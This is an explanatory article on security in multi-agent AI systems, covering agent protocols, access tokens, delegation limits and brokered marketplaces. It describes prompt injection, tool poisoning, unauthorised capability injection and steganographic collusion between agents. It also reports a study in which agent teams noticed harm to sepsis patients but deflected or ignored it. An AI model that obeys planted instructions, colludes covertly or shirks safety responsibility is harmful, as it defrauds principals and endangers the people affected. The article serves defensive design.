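# Trust and security in multi-agent systems: single-organisation, brokered and decentralised deployment

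## The three deployment models and the two threats

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that can affect one another's behaviour. Two agents may exchange messages, call each other through a software interface, or read and edit the same files. Security depends on what the people responsible for one agent can safely assume about who runs the others, what those agents may do, and who can step in when one misbehaves. A company can settle these matters by itself if it runs all the agents, but not once its agents begin to deal with those of suppliers, customers and strangers.

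Such dealings are still uncommon. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes the market in mid-2026, drawing on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Most agents worked inside one company, on tasks such as coding, research and scheduling, or served customers under tight restrictions. Few companies had deliberately connected agents to each other, except in coding, where one agent often starts several others to work on parts of a job. Consumers' own agents had also begun to use services that companies had built for people.

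### Agents, tools and protocols

An LLM-based agent is a large language model (LLM) inside a program that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, the program carries it out and returns the outcome to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. Reid and colleagues call the program the harness. They do not count a single prompt or a fixed sequence of model calls as an agent, because neither has this loop. "Plan" here refers to a pattern of outputs and does not imply human-like understanding.

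A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can call to get information or change something, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. A capability is something an agent can do because it has a tool, a skill (a package of instructions that it loads when needed), a permission or a communication channel. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is accountable for it.

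An agent communication protocol is a published set of rules for messages between an agent and a tool, or between two agents. It specifies how one side describes itself, how the other side logs in, what a request looks like and how results come back. This lets programs from different makers work together without custom code for each pair. Four protocols recur in discussions of multi-agent security.

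The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. On request, it returns a list of them, with a plain-language description of each and the format for calling it. The harness passes this list to the model, sends any call the model selects, and feeds the result back into the loop. Whoever runs the server therefore writes text that the model reads, which matters a good deal for security. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026 and, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, makes the protocol stateless, so the two sides no longer open a session with a handshake.

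The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Google announced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) breaks an exchange into five steps. The client, which is the agent requesting the work, fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, which describes that agent's skills, address and login requirements. The client reads the card, then logs in by one of the listed methods and sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task, which moves through fixed states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". Finally, the remote agent returns the results as documents, images or data. The client sees only what the remote agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools.

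A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP. The foundation announced the move on 17 August in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Ten days later, the project's maintainers gave its status there as "Growth Stage" in *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026). The foundation now hosts the two most prominent protocols and, by its own count, had 305 member organisations by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

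The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) is no longer a separate project. IBM Research launched it in March 2025 for BeeAI, its open-source agent platform, and donated both to the Linux Foundation the same month. ACP sent multi-part messages, such as text with images, over ordinary web requests and allowed delayed replies. In August 2025, Blair and Segal (2025) announced on behalf of IBM and Google, in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, that ACP would merge into A2A. The ACP team began winding down development, and BeeAI switched to A2A. The abbreviation still causes confusion because it also refers to two unrelated protocols, as Branscombe (2026) notes in *The protocol proliferation problem*. These are the Agent Client Protocol for coding tools and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe.

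The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is for agents that meet on the open internet with no platform between them. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by Ericsson engineers for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how it works. An agent's host publishes a machine-readable description at a known address and ties the agent's identity to a decentralised identifier (DID), whose holder proves control with a cryptographic key. Indexing services then collect these descriptions, much as search engines collect web pages. An open-source community develops ANP, with looser governance than MCP or A2A. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many web standards, published a first draft of the ANP white paper in May 2025 (W3C, 2025), but drafts from such groups are not W3C standards. A member of the ANP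 community and co-authors from China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom and Huawei have also submitted a draft framework for agent networks to the IETF (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025).

Two of the four are further along than the others. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared package downloads, code activity and similar public figures as of November 2026 and concluded that communication and tool access have largely converged on A2A and MCP. Identity and delegation (one agent handing a task, and some of its authority, to another) have many competing approaches and no clear winner. Edwards heads two identity companies and so has an interest in that gap, but anyone can count the competing specifications.

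### Who can bind both agents?

A protocol specifies the form of messages but not who is in charge. The three deployment models differ in who can set and enforce rules that bind both agents in an interaction.

An imaginary publishing house has a purchasing agent that buys paper. Before spending money, it sends the order to an approval agent, which checks it against the budget. The publisher runs both agents and can rewrite their instructions, read their logs, withdraw a permission or switch either off. This is the single-organisation model, and the answer to the question is the organisation itself.

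The purchasing agent buys routine stock through an online marketplace, where paper mills and wholesalers have their own selling agents. The publisher and the mills cannot inspect each other's agents, but they all accepted the marketplace's terms when they joined, and the marketplace can block or record an order or suspend a seller. In this brokered model, the marketplace is the broker, the intermediary that admits, routes, records or restricts exchanges between agents of different principals. It controls only what happens on the marketplace, so it can bar a mill's agent but cannot reprogram it.

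In the decentralised model, no party can bind or exclude all participants. Suppose the marketplace runs out of a recycled paper, and the purchasing agent finds it on the open web from a seller nobody at the publisher has heard of. The two agents rely on domain names, web servers and perhaps a payment network, whose operators have not agreed to police the sale. A directory may drop the seller, but the seller can join another. Contract law may still apply to the two companies, but a court acts on the companies, not their agents, and works far more slowly than the agents trade. The publisher would also have to find out who the seller is.

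Reid and colleagues similarly sort deployments into three tiers (singular governance, federated governance and open environments) by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. In the singular tier, trust rests on the organisation knowing where each agent came from. In the federated tier, a shared framework mediates trust. In open environments, the parties must verify each other or do without trust. The singular tier corresponds to the single-organisation model and the open tier to the decentralised one. The federated tier is broader than the brokered model because its rules may be set by a mediating party or "by multilateral agreement" among the participants.

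That difference matters in practice. Suppose the publisher and four mills sign a joint contract on how their agents will trade, and connect the agents directly. Reid and colleagues would class this as a federated system. It has binding rules but no broker, so no intermediary can stop a bad message, and an injured party must use the contract's dispute procedure. Evidence about what a platform can block or record therefore does not apply to such a consortium, even though both belong to the same tier. The tiers only classify deployments, and Reid and colleagues did not measure how often each kind fails.

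Jimenez and colleagues start from a narrower question, namely who controls the set of agents that others can discover. They distinguish five settings:

- a set of agents that ships with an application;
- a company network under a local administrator;
- a known partner, whose agents a client finds through the partner's domain name;
- a consortium whose members share their listings;
- free search across the internet.

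The company network fits the single-organisation model, and free search fits the decentralised one. How the cases in between are classified depends on what the parties have agreed and whether an intermediary enforces it. Controlling which agents can be found gives less power than controlling how they behave. A search engine may determine which paper sellers the purchasing agent finds but have no way to make them deliver.

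An organisation can also misjudge which deployment model it is using. Reid and colleagues warn about this in systems that a company built for human customers or suppliers. If the publisher's customer-service agent answers a message from a reader's personal agent, it is dealing with an agent the publisher does not govern, even if that agent does not appear on the system diagram.

### One protocol, three models

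Early accounts tied each protocol to a setting. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) matched ACP with local systems, A2A with large-scale enterprise work and ANP with marketplaces on the open internet. It proposed that organisations adopt the protocols in stages, beginning with MCP and ending with ANP. These pairings fairly summarised the designers' intentions, but they do not show who controls a given deployment, and the merger of ACP into A2A soon removed one of them.

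A2A alone can serve all three of the publisher's purchases. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways to find an Agent Card. An engineer can write the details directly into the client's settings, which suits the in-house approval agent. A client can query a curated registry, a directory that lists agents by skill or provider; the marketplace could run one and show it only to members. Or the remote agent's owner can place the card at a standard address on a website, where any client that knows the domain can fetch it, which is probably how the unknown seller would publish its card. A registry can also work inside a single firm, without a broker. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* documents a registry in which a caller needs permissions from the cloud project's access system.

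The messages that follow may be identical in all three cases, but the cases differ in who could have stopped them. A2A does not define a standard interface for registries or a procedure for admitting agents to one, so admission, where a broker exercises most of its power, is outside the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation maintains the text of A2A as a neutral body, but the protocol has no central operator, and the foundation cannot suspend a dishonest paper seller who follows the specification. Since version 1.0, a seller can sign an Agent Card cryptographically, which ties the card to the holder of a certain key but does not show whether the paper exists.

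Existing uses of A2A span a similar range. The Agentic AI Foundation lists the large cloud platforms, Huawei's phone assistant, which hands tasks to agents inside apps, and a project by Google and PayPal in which shopping agents deal with merchants' agents. The foundation promotes the protocol, and its list does not include usage volumes. Reid and colleagues also found only sparse connections between agents in their consultations, so the list is better evidence of A2A's range than of its scale.

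### Two threats

One danger in all three models is unauthorised capability injection, in which an agent gains a capability that its responsible principal did not approve, or someone leads it to use one. Suppose the unknown paper seller replies with a link to an MCP server for calculating freight costs, and the purchasing agent connects to it. The publisher approved an agent that searches, orders and pays, but its agent now also calls a stranger's software and sends it whatever data the call contains.

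The phrase is a working label, not an established term, for several attacks and failures that have their own names. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Other attackers tamper with the skill packages that agents load. In a confused-deputy attack, a party that lacks a permission gets an agent that has it to act on the party's behalf. Agents may also start further agents that nobody authorised.

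The nearest general concept is what Reid and colleagues call dynamic substrate extension, where the substrate is the shared medium through which agents interact. While an agent runs, it can gain access to channels, tools or references that nobody governed when the system was designed. Reid and colleagues class this as a risk factor, meaning that it makes failure more likely but is not itself a failure. That classification seems right, since users often want agents to gain access in this way. Jimenez and colleagues treat the search for new tools as an ordinary step in an agent's loop, in which an agent that lacks the tools for a task queries a directory and adds what it finds to its working set. This step may look the same technically whether or not the principal would have agreed to it.

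Prompt injection is distinct from capability injection, although the two often occur together. It means planting instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a message, in the hope that the model will follow them. A planted instruction to send the payment for paper to another bank account abuses a payment tool that the publisher approved, so no capability has changed. A planted instruction to connect to the freight server is one way to inject a capability. A capability can also be injected without a planted instruction, for instance when the operator of an approved MCP server adds a function in an update. A filter for suspicious text would miss the added function, and a strict list of permitted tools would not stop the diverted payment.

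Attackers are already attempting prompt injection. Reid and colleagues cite Riegler and Gautam's count of 506 attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Reid and colleagues describe some injection attacks designed to make an agent upvote a post, which it may well have permission to do, and others designed to make it run a command with its own login credentials filled in. The count does not show how many attempts succeeded.

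The other threat is collusion, which is coordination between agents that benefits them or their principals and breaks the rules or harms those the rules protect. Two selling agents might keep the marketplace price of paper high by matching each other's offers. Reid and colleagues separate explicit collusion, in which the agents communicate openly about strategy, from tacit collusion, in which each adapts to what it observes the other doing. They add a steganographic form, in which the agents use signals that escape detection. "Collude", like "plan", refers to behaviour and its effects, so the term applies even when no principal asked for the coordination and nobody can show that it was intended.

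Their definition covers only agents of different principals, and only conduct that a shared framework prohibits. A wider definition is more useful across the three models. It also covers the publisher's own two agents, if they get into the habit of splitting large orders so that each part stays under the approval limit, and sellers on the open web, where there may be no shared framework but competition law still protects buyers.

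The two threats require different kinds of inspection. To find an unauthorised capability, an auditor with access to the agent can compare its tools and channels with what its principal approved. Colluding agents may each stay within their permissions, so the auditor has to compare the behaviour of several agents, which may belong to companies that do not share their logs. The threats overlap when the unauthorised capability is a communication channel. For example, if the freight server also lets the selling agents of rival mills leave notes for one another, the agents can use this connection, which no mill approved, to fix the price of paper.

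## How trust works when one organisation runs every agent

An organisation that runs all its agents usually manages their identities and permissions through an identity service, the kind of system that already logs employees in to email and payroll. This service is the trust root, meaning that the other checks ultimately depend on it.

### An internal request, step by step

Suppose the publisher's purchasing agent wants the approval agent to check a £300 order for paper. A typical exchange has six steps:

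1. The purchasing agent proves its identity to the identity service, for instance with a private key that the publisher installed along with the agent.
2. The identity service looks up what the agent may do and issues an access token, a short piece of data that the agent attaches to its requests. The token might last ten minutes.
3. The purchasing agent sends the order and the token to the approval agent over an encrypted connection.
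4. The approval agent's harness checks the token before the model reads the order.
5. If the token passes, the approval agent compares the order with the budget and replies.
6. The harness logs the request, the identity on the token and the outcome.

The check in step 4 covers the token's issuer, audience, scope and expiry. The issuer must be the publisher's own identity service. The audience, which is the recipient named in the token, must be the approval agent, so that nobody can reuse a token issued for the warehouse agent. The scope, which is the list of actions the token permits, must include asking for approval. The expiry time must be in the future, which limits how long a stolen token is useful. Ordinary code makes these comparisons, not the language model, so a planted instruction that changes what the model writes cannot make an expired token valid.

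Many identity services issue tokens as signed JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT has a header that names the signing method, a body that lists facts such as the issuer, audience and expiry time, and a signature. The identity service signs the token with a private key that only it holds, and any agent can verify the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the body, for example to raise a payment limit, the signature no longer matches.

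The receiving agent therefore does not have to contact the identity service for every request. However, when an administrator withdraws a permission, tokens already issued keep working until they expire. Short token lifetimes limit this delay.

### Tokens in MCP and A2A

Both main protocols can use OAuth 2, a widely used framework for giving a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues tokens, a client presents them and a resource server accepts or rejects them. A client can get a token in its own name, which suits an agent on a scheduled job. It can also send a user to a login page to approve the access, and the token then represents what that user allowed.

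*Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, defines the MCP server as a resource server. A client that calls without a token gets an error and a pointer to the right authorisation server. The client requests a token there, naming the MCP server it wants to use, and attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must verify that the token names it as the audience. It returns error 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and error 403 if the token's scope is too narrow, in which case the client can request a token with a wider scope.

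Authorisation is optional in MCP, so these rules apply only if the operator turns it on. Servers that support authorisation must check the token's audience, but the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) only recommends short token lifetimes.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows more choice, listing five login methods that an Agent Card can name: API keys, standard web authentication, OAuth 2, OpenID Connect (a login layer on top of OAuth) and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. It mentions JWTs only as an example of a token format. An agent can thus comply with A2A while requiring only an API key, which has no scope or expiry time for the receiver to check.

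Scope is also harder to check in A2A than in MCP, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. AGNTCY builds identity software for agents, so it has an interest in such gaps, but its comparison follows from the message formats. An MCP call names the tool, so a rule can allow or deny the tool by name. An A2A message has no field for the requested skill, so the receiving agent infers it from free text. The publisher can easily write a rule against an MCP tool called "issue_refund", but to block a refund requested in an A2A message, it has to check the action that the receiving agent goes on to take.

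### Delegation and the confused deputy

In the exchange so far, the agent acted on its own behalf. With delegation, it acts for a person or another agent, and valid tokens are no longer enough.

Suppose an editor at the publisher may spend up to £500 per order, and the purchasing agent up to £10,000 because it buys for the whole company. The editor asks the agent to order paper for £2,000. The agent calls the payment service with its own token, which has the right issuer, audience, scope and expiry time. The service pays because £2,000 is below the agent's limit, so the editor has spent four times the permitted amount even though every check worked.

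This is the confused deputy problem. It can happen without an attacker, since the editor may have forgotten the limit. An outsider with no spending rights could get the same result by planting an instruction in a supplier's email.

The remedy is to limit each request to what everyone in the chain may do. If *A* stands for the set of actions open to each party, then

*A*(effective) = *A*(user) ∩ *A*(first agent) ∩ *A*(second agent) ∩ …

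where ∩ is the intersection, the actions that all the sets have in common. For spending limits, the intersection is the smallest limit. The editor's request has an effective limit of £500, the lower of £500 and £10,000, so the payment service refuses the £2,000 order and would accept one for £300. If the purchasing agent passes the job to a sub-agent that may pay only paper mills, and at most £1,000, the result is £500 and only to paper mills. Delegation can shrink authority but never enlarge it. The rule also protects the agent's own limit: a finance director who may spend £50,000 can spend only £10,000 through this agent.

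Neither protocol does this calculation, so the payment service or a policy program in front of it must do it. AGNTCY applies the same principle in a proposed A2A extension, where the client would declare the operation it wants. The declaration could narrow the client's existing permissions but not widen them, since otherwise any agent could gain permissions by claiming them.

The intersection rule needs some additions in practice. Four £500 orders each pass a limit on single orders, so the payment service must also keep a running total of the editor's spending. Some useful tasks break the rule. A manager who may not read individual salaries might reasonably ask an agent for the department's average, so the publisher has to grant the manager a separate right to averages.

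Sometimes the user needs more authority. A manager with a £5,000 limit can approve the editor's £2,000 order, which then goes through under the manager's rights. A2A has a task state in which an agent pauses to ask for authorisation, and the request can pass back through a chain of agents until it reaches a person. But AGNTCY notes that the protocol does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it. The publisher must therefore decide whether approval of one order also covers the next.

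### Passing on the user's identity

The payment service can apply the editor's limit only if it can identify the editor as the source of the request. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026), a blog post on identity products, compares the ways a gateway between agents and tools can pass that identity on. The table applies them to the £2,000 order.

| What reaches the payment service | Whom it identifies | Result |
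|---|---|---|
| The agent's own token | The agent | The service pays |
| The editor's original token | The editor | A service that follows MCP rejects it, because it names another audience |
| A separate note naming the editor | The editor, if the note is genuine | The service refuses the order, but a forged note could name someone with a higher limit |
| A new token in the editor's name | The editor | The service refuses the order, but its log omits the agent |
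| A new token naming both | The editor and the agent | The service refuses the order and logs both |

Trent recommends the last option, which uses an OAuth extension called token exchange. The agent submits the token it received to the authorisation server, which issues a new one for the next service, with the user as the subject and the agent in a separate "actor" field. A token in the editor's name alone would also stop this order, but the agent's limit would no longer apply, so the finance director could spend the full £50,000. AGNTCY gives an illustrative example of a token that names a user and two agents in sequence, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time, but it does not yet issue such tokens.

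The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids a server from forwarding the token it received when it calls another service. The server must obtain a separate token for that service. MCP also warns of a confused deputy problem in proxy servers, which connect many clients to one outside service. The outside service knows only the proxy, so a user's earlier consent to the proxy could also let in a stranger's client. The proxy must therefore ask the user to approve each newly registered client.

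According to Trent, the user's identity usually gets lost once a request has passed from one agent to another and then to a tool. Trent's post gives no figures, but a company that uses A2A has described the problem in detail.

### What Eon had to add to A2A

Eon runs a cloud data platform. Its assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a company's cloud systems, customers and support requests by passing each one to a specialist agent. About twenty of these agents run inside one program, so they need no protocol to communicate. Eon connected others through A2A, including a triage agent with production credentials that Buzz should not hold and an agent that interprets the company's data definitions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, written by Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon in August 2026, describes what was missing.

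A2A had no dedicated field for the user's identity. Without it, the remote agent would answer as a general service account. This affected the answers as well as the permissions, because teams and regions can define a term such as "active customer" differently. Eon put the user's name in the conversation identifier, a field A2A provides for grouping related messages. The remote agent extracts the name and reads the data catalogue with that user's own token, so the user's role limits the answer.

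This works because Eon owns both the client and the server. Version 1.0 of A2A advises clients not to send their own identifier unless they understand how the server will process it, and another organisation's agent would have no reason to look for a name in that identifier. Eon was still using version 0.3 when Schifter wrote, but AGNTCY's analysis finds a related gap in version 1.0, which does not define a credential that ties an approval to a particular task.

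The other gap was provenance, the record of where an answer came from. A remote agent might report that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, but a colleague who reads this later cannot check it without knowing which data and definitions the agent used. Eon wrote an A2A extension that sends this context alongside the text. Other companies' agents would need custom code to interpret it, because A2A has no registry where they can look up what an extension means.

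Eon would choose A2A again, mainly because customers can add agents without Eon changing its own software. This is one company's account of its own system. Still, it shows that a user's rights do not automatically pass from one agent to the next, even when one company owns every agent. The owner can fix this on its own, but a fix is harder when another company runs the receiving agent.

### What the internal checks assume

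Designs for a single organisation often leave their trust assumptions unstated, but *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states them. Its framework for agents that change engineering designs assumes that one organisation controls the identity roots, engineering data, tool permissions, approved design versions and rules of accountability. It excludes trust negotiation between companies and the division of responsibility among them.

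For the publisher's agents, the assumptions come down to four things being sound:

- **The identity service.** Anyone who steals its signing key can issue a valid token for any user or agent, and every receiving agent will accept it.
- **The administrators.** They decide who may do what, and one mistake can spread widely. In Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, for example, an administrator can authorise a connection to an MCP server once, and employees then inherit access through their existing groups.
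- **The logs.** If an agent can edit its own log, or the log records only what the agent reported, investigators cannot reconstruct what happened.
- **The model supplier.** Few organisations train their own models. A flaw or a hidden behaviour in a supplier's model reaches every agent that uses it, and the organisation can replace the model but usually cannot inspect how the supplier trained it.

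The publisher can depend less on each of these, for instance by keeping the signing key in special hardware or requiring two administrators to approve major changes. It cannot remove the dependence entirely, because somebody has to hold the key and approve the changes.

Wang and colleagues also show why an accurate log can mislead. In their hypothetical example, agents redesign a cooling plate for a battery, and a design agent is supposed to widen the channels from 1.5 to 1.6 millimetres. The design program saves the file and reports success, but the width is still 1.5 millimetres. The agent had a valid identity and permission to edit, and the log correctly records a successful call. Only a check of the saved design would reveal the error. They tested parts of their framework, but they present handoffs between several agents as a design extension and tested only the interfaces.

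### Why common ownership is not enough

Even if all four assumptions hold, agents with valid credentials can still fail together, partly because they often share a model. If the publisher's purchasing and approval agents use the same model, an invoice that misleads the first may well mislead the second. Reid and colleagues list common weaknesses of language models, including made-up answers, misstated confidence and sensitivity to small changes in wording. A second agent built on the same model is likely to have them too.

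Suppose two agents check the same invoices and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same bad invoice 1% of the time. That rises to 10% if they always err on the same invoices, because the second agent then catches nothing the first missed. For two agents with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between their errors, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the independent rate. These figures are illustrative, and the real correlation depends on the models, the instructions and the task.

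Using different models does not guarantee that agents are independent either, because they may rely on the same data. In the cooling-plate example, two reports agree because both come from the same faulty simulation mesh, so Wang and colleagues would not count them as independent evidence. The publisher would have the same problem if both its agents took the price of paper from one outdated spreadsheet.

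Another weakness is that sub-agents can outlive their tasks. The purchasing agent might start a sub-agent to watch paper prices, then place the order and finish while the sub-agent keeps running. A short-lived token does not necessarily stop it, because MCP allows refresh tokens, which a client can use to obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire. AGNTCY observes that the usual OAuth process does not tie a token to the life of a task. The publisher can switch off any agent it knows about, so it needs a list of running sub-agents and a rule that ends them and cancels their tokens when the parent task ends.

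Agents may also defer to one another. If the purchasing agent writes that the finance department has already cleared an order, the approval agent may accept this instead of checking. Wang and colleagues' design guards against this by requiring the receiving agent at each handoff to verify the object and obtain its own authority, whatever the previous agent reported. This rule covers facts that a program can look up, but it helps less when each agent does its own part correctly and none of them checks the whole.

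### Diffusion of responsibility in agent teams

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested for this last problem by giving the same task to a single agent and to teams of agents built on the same model, then comparing the results. The teams contained no attackers and no agents with conflicting goals.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs an average of $1,445 per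 patient even with no false alarms, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The coding agents shared their files but could not message each other. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models and ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

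The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

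To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Some agents that noticed a problem passed responsibility to another agent, explained the problem away or ignored it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

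Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to 3.9 points, so these behaviours explained 84% of the original gap. This does not fully prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them instead of assigning them at random. The explanation was also weaker for the news task, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

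Having agents review each other's work made little difference, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, and one coding agent acted as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program. This raised the sepsis score by 31.8 points over the ordinary team and brought it into the range of single agents on every model. On the news task, it closed most of the gap with single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

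The results come only from Claude models doing simulated work with an artificial conflict between goals. The experiment also judges good behaviour by comparison with the single agent, which makes sense only if that agent handles the trade-off well. Because single agents and teams used the same model, the gap between them reflects how the teams divided the work, not a flaw that all agents shared. The experiment does not show whether a team of different models would do better.

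The remedy conflicts with the usual advice to give each agent as few rights as possible. The safety lead worked partly because it could change any file, including other agents' files. Such wide rights also make it an attractive target for a confused-deputy attack, and Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their teams against attackers. The publisher could let the safety lead read everything and stop a release, but require the responsible agent to make the repairs. This would limit the damage from a hijacked lead, but might bring back some of the deflection it was meant to prevent.

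## What a broker does and what it must be trusted with

Participants in the brokered model rely on the broker to admit members, check messages and keep records, so their security depends partly on the broker's conduct. The publisher's purchase of routine paper through the online marketplace shows what this work involves.

### One purchase, from admission to dispute

Before their agents trade, the publisher and the mills each join the marketplace as organisations. Reid and colleagues divide what the members of such a system share into an agreement layer and an infrastructure layer. The agreement layer is the contract, which covers what each principal promises, how it must configure its agents, who bears a loss and how the parties settle disputes. The infrastructure layer is technical and includes message formats, a common identity system and reputation scores. When a company joins, the marketplace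 checks that it is who it claims to be and records the public keys its agents will use.

When the publisher runs low on paper, its purchasing agent proves to the marketplace that it holds the private key matching one of those public keys. It then searches the marketplace's registry, picks a mill and asks for a quote. The marketplace passes the request to the mill's selling agent and returns the answer.

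Before passing on each message, the marketplace's software checks it against a schema, a fixed format with fields for quantity, price and delivery date, and rejects an order that has no price. It also sets quotas, such as fifty requests an hour per agent, so that one faulty agent cannot overload the mills. Even when a message fits the schema, the two sides may interpret a field differently. The mill might take "deadline" to mean the day the paper leaves, and the publisher the day it arrives. Reid and colleagues recommend that the contract define such terms, and that each agent issue a structured statement of the deal before either commits, so that a person or a program can compare the two statements.

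A broker can enforce only the rules it knows. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware in a marketplace. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The marketplace cannot enforce the company's internal limit because it cannot see it, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could have prevented the purchase by asking for confirmation before committing, and a cooling-off period in the marketplace's rules would have given the company time to cancel.

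The marketplace logs each message, and the log is evidence if the paper arrives late and the publisher opens a dispute. If the mill keeps breaking the rules, the marketplace can shut out its agent. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, distinguish temporary suspension from revocation, which permanently cancels a credential. Both take time to reach every participant. If a participant's software refreshes its list of suspended agents hourly, it may keep dealing with a newly suspended agent for up to an hour. If the software cannot reach the list at all, it must either refuse every agent or accept agents it cannot check. King and colleagues recommend refusing when the stakes are high, and otherwise accepting, logging the exchange and checking later.

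### Four roles that different parties can hold

The marketplace in this example has four roles, each of which requires a different kind of trust.

| Role | What its holder does | What participants trust it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Lists agents, answers searches and sometimes vets the tools on offer | Keep the listings genuine and rank them fairly |
| Message relay | Carries messages between agents | Deliver every message promptly and unaltered to the right agent |
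| Policy gateway | Checks messages against the rules and blocks those that fail | Apply the same rules to everyone and keep what it reads private |
| Rule-setter | Writes the terms, admits members and expels them | Follow its own rules and not write them to favour itself |

A trade association could write the rules while a cloud company relays the messages and each member runs its own gateway. Google's Agent Mesh, a network for connecting agents and services, splits the work similarly. *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026), a draft from AGNTCY, describes how it works. A control plane admits members, issues their credentials and distributes policy. Routers hold the directory and pass on traffic when two members cannot connect directly. A program called a node runs beside each service and decides whether to accept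 a call.

The split limits what any one party can do. A company that only relays messages can lose an order but cannot hide a mill from the search results. The split also makes faults harder to trace, since an order that never arrives may have failed at the registry, the relay or either gateway. It gives no protection if one company owns all four.

### How identity crosses the boundary

The mill has no reason to accept a token from the publisher's identity service, which it does not run. Under federation, one organisation agrees to rely on identities confirmed by another's service. The two sides first exchange the public keys that verify each other's signatures. They then usually use token exchange instead of accepting each other's tokens directly, because each side wants to set its own scopes and limits.

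King and colleagues set out such an exchange in six steps, which fit the paper order as follows:

1. The purchasing agent presents its token from the publisher's identity service to a gateway and states what it wants to do.
2. The gateway checks this against its policy and asks an authorisation server to exchange the token.
3. The server issues a new, short-lived token that is valid only in the mill's domain and only for this task.
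4. The selling agent receives the request with the new token and a signed record of who started the task and which agents passed it on.
5. The gateway and the selling agent check that nobody has revoked the credentials.
6. Both sides write audit records that carry the same workflow identifier, so that an investigator can later join them.

The record in step 4 can also limit further delegation, for instance by allowing the selling agent to pass the task on only once. The framework is a design, with no test results. King and colleagues published it in March 2026 as an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF. It expired that September without becoming a standard.

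With token exchange, the mill can check that the publisher's identity service vouched for the request, but not whether an editor approved the order. Anyone who stole the publisher's signing key could obtain valid tokens for the mill's domain. The authorisation server is as sensitive as the key, because if the marketplace runs it, the marketplace could issue a token in the publisher's name for an order the publisher never made.

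A broker also hides the sender from the receiver. An encrypted web connection normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects each connection separately. When the publisher's connection ends at the marketplace and the marketplace opens its own to the mill, the mill's software receives the marketplace's certificate. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the agent also sign the request, including a digest of its content. The signature stays valid through any number of proxies, but becomes invalid if a broker alters the order. The broker could still send a genuine order twice, so the receiver must also check the request's expiry time and unique identifier.

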